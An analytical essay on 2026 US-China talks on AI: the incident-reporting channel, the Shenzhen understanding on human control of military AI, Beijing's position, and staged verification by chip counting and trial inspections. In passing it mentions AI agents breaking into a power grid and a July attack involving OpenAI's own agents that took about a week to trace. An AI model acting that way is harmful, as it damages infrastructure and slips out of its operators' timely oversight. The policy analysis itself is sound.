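When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter, AI company employees asked only for the tools to slow AI research later. That request is compatible with Sacks's view that a verified deal is impossible today.

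As Washington and Beijing prepared for talks, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). Anthropic, by contrast, expects Beijing to be more willing to negotiate when China is far behind. If each side thinks the other is negotiating from weakness, both have a reason to wait for better terms.

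China's Commerce Ministry said the first session of the China-US dialogue on AI took place in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the session. Officials who also handle tariffs and chip sales can offer something in return for restraint, but they may let a trade dispute hold up the safety talks.

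At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi made the dialogue official and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements side by side. The wording is almost the same, but the American text says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two countries had agreed to use the American term. This could cause trouble later, because a treaty against superintelligence would need a word for AI far beyond human ability, and Washington now uses that word for AI in general, including chatbots.

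An incident channel would be useful if AI agents broke into another country's power grid, because that country's government might think the attack was deliberate. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. The investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who staffs each end of the line. A stolen model, a hacked computer and a market crash would need different experts and replies. Even OpenAI took about a week to connect the July attack with its own agents, so officials on an early call might not yet know what happened.

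On 10 November, Bessent described a larger agenda in a speech in New York, though nothing in it would limit what either country builds. He expected the two sides to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

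Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. The governments didn't put this in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua's account was vaguer, with Xi telling Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

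The Shenzhen understanding covers more than an earlier one but is less firm. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment. Neither government has explained what counts as a major military action under the Shenzhen understanding, how much a person must do, or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even a strict rule might achieve little if a commander has seconds to approve a machine's advice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

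Still, the understanding may hold without inspectors, because no leader wants to lose control of an army. Bessent told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why it was possible, and in the same interview he insisted that America must stay ahead (quoted by Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). So far the two governments have agreed only to things that put neither at a disadvantage.

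Trump's own position was unclear. In Shenzhen he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. After the summit, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, though not if the rules destroyed trillions of dollars of value. He also spoke of "joint guardrails" but repeated that whoever wins the race wins.

The two governments set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News. There seems to be no public record of whether it took place or what happened there. Trump and Xi also planned to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to a post by Trump quoted in Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026). That would be their fourth meeting of the year, and it was still days away when The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation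 of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) appeared on 3 December.

Even modest agreements between the American and Chinese militaries can move slowly. The two sides discussed crisis communication in Washington in early November and safety at sea in Shanghai later that month. But a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing revealed after the September summit, remained unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed about it. A limit on AI training would require both countries to give up much more, and would also need inspectors.

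### What Beijing says it wants

Beijing publicly supports talks, human control of AI and joint work on its governance. At the White House in September, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. According to Financial Express' *US-China talks*, he described their economic competition as a race in which each tries to catch up with the other, with no final winner or loser. That is close to what Prasad and Welch call an indefinite race, whereas Trump talks about a definite one. If both men mean what they say, Xi has less reason than Trump to fear a short pause.

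None of these statements includes an offer to limit how capable AI may become. When the heads of American companies called for a slowdown in September, Beijing dismissed it as fearmongering. Chinese officials speak of developing AI and governing it together, and they treat American restrictions as the main obstacle. In June, a commentary in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, said the world didn't want an "AI Iron Curtain", the South China Morning Post reported. On 12 November, an editorial in the state-run China Daily accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

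Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated the complaint on 4 December, saying the "abuse of export controls" and a "technological iron curtain" were unpopular, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Yet Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack or were trained on sensitive data. So it accepts that at least its own government may need to restrict dangerous AI.

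It is hard to tell whether Beijing truly opposes a slowdown or is holding out for better terms. A country that is behind in AI has good reason to reject a freeze that would keep it behind. It might accept one that came with access to chips, or one that let it catch up first. Washington could test this by offering a small concession, such as taking a few Chinese organisations off the Entity List or relaxing one chip rule, in return for a joint trial of inspections. If Beijing refused even that, Sacks's view of China would look much stronger.

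### Which steps can come first?

The two governments could take several small steps without any inspections. They could agree on what counts as an incident, name the people who would take a call about one, practise with a false alarm, and put the Shenzhen understanding in writing. Exchanging test methods is slightly riskier, because a good test for biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, but most methods for checking whether an agent obeys its limits don't have this problem.

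More ambitiously, each country could impose similar duties on its own companies. In the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Each government would enforce the rules at home, so neither would need inspectors in the other's data centres. The rules would also have to cover models that companies use only internally, and be light enough that a country could keep them even if it suspected the other of cheating.

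If America stopped training advanced AI and China secretly continued, America could lose its lead within about a year. Both governments would therefore need a reasonable count of chips and access to large data centres before they could accept a limit on training. A limit on automated AI research would require even more verification, because inspectors would have to know what companies' models were doing every day.

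Trial inspections could connect the small steps to the large ones. Each country might open one commercial data centre that holds none of its best models and let the other's experts try to detect a practice training run there. Neither would give up any of its lead, and both would learn how often the detection methods fail. This would also avoid Baruch and Gromyko's quarrel, because both countries would open up at the same time. Scher and colleagues similarly want to start with transparency and confidence-building and work up to the full agreement.

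Dividing a deal into stages also makes it easier to keep. Suppose each stage is worth 1 to a country if both comply, while a country that cheats gets 3 once and ends the deal. With only one stage, a country gains more by cheating. If both expect at least three more stages after the present one, complying is worth at least 4 and cheating only 3. This works as long as neither knows which stage will be the last and no single breach is decisive. As AI gets stronger, one breach may become worth much more than 3, so countries should put the strictest checks in place before that happens.

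The history of arms control partly supports the hope that small steps lead to large ones. America and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. But they took another nine years to limit missile launchers, and 15 more to agree to intrusive inspections. Between 1963 and the mid-1980s, their combined nuclear stockpiles roughly doubled.

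There may not be that much time with AI, since some members of the AI Futures Project expect the time to slow down aggressively to come as early as 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" any time soon, according to The Straits Times. He may well be right, but a serious accident could change leaders' minds within weeks, as the missile crisis helped to do. Governments can't train inspectors or find millions of chips that quickly. If the two countries want a slowdown to be possible after such an accident, they have to start counting chips and running trial inspections before it happens.
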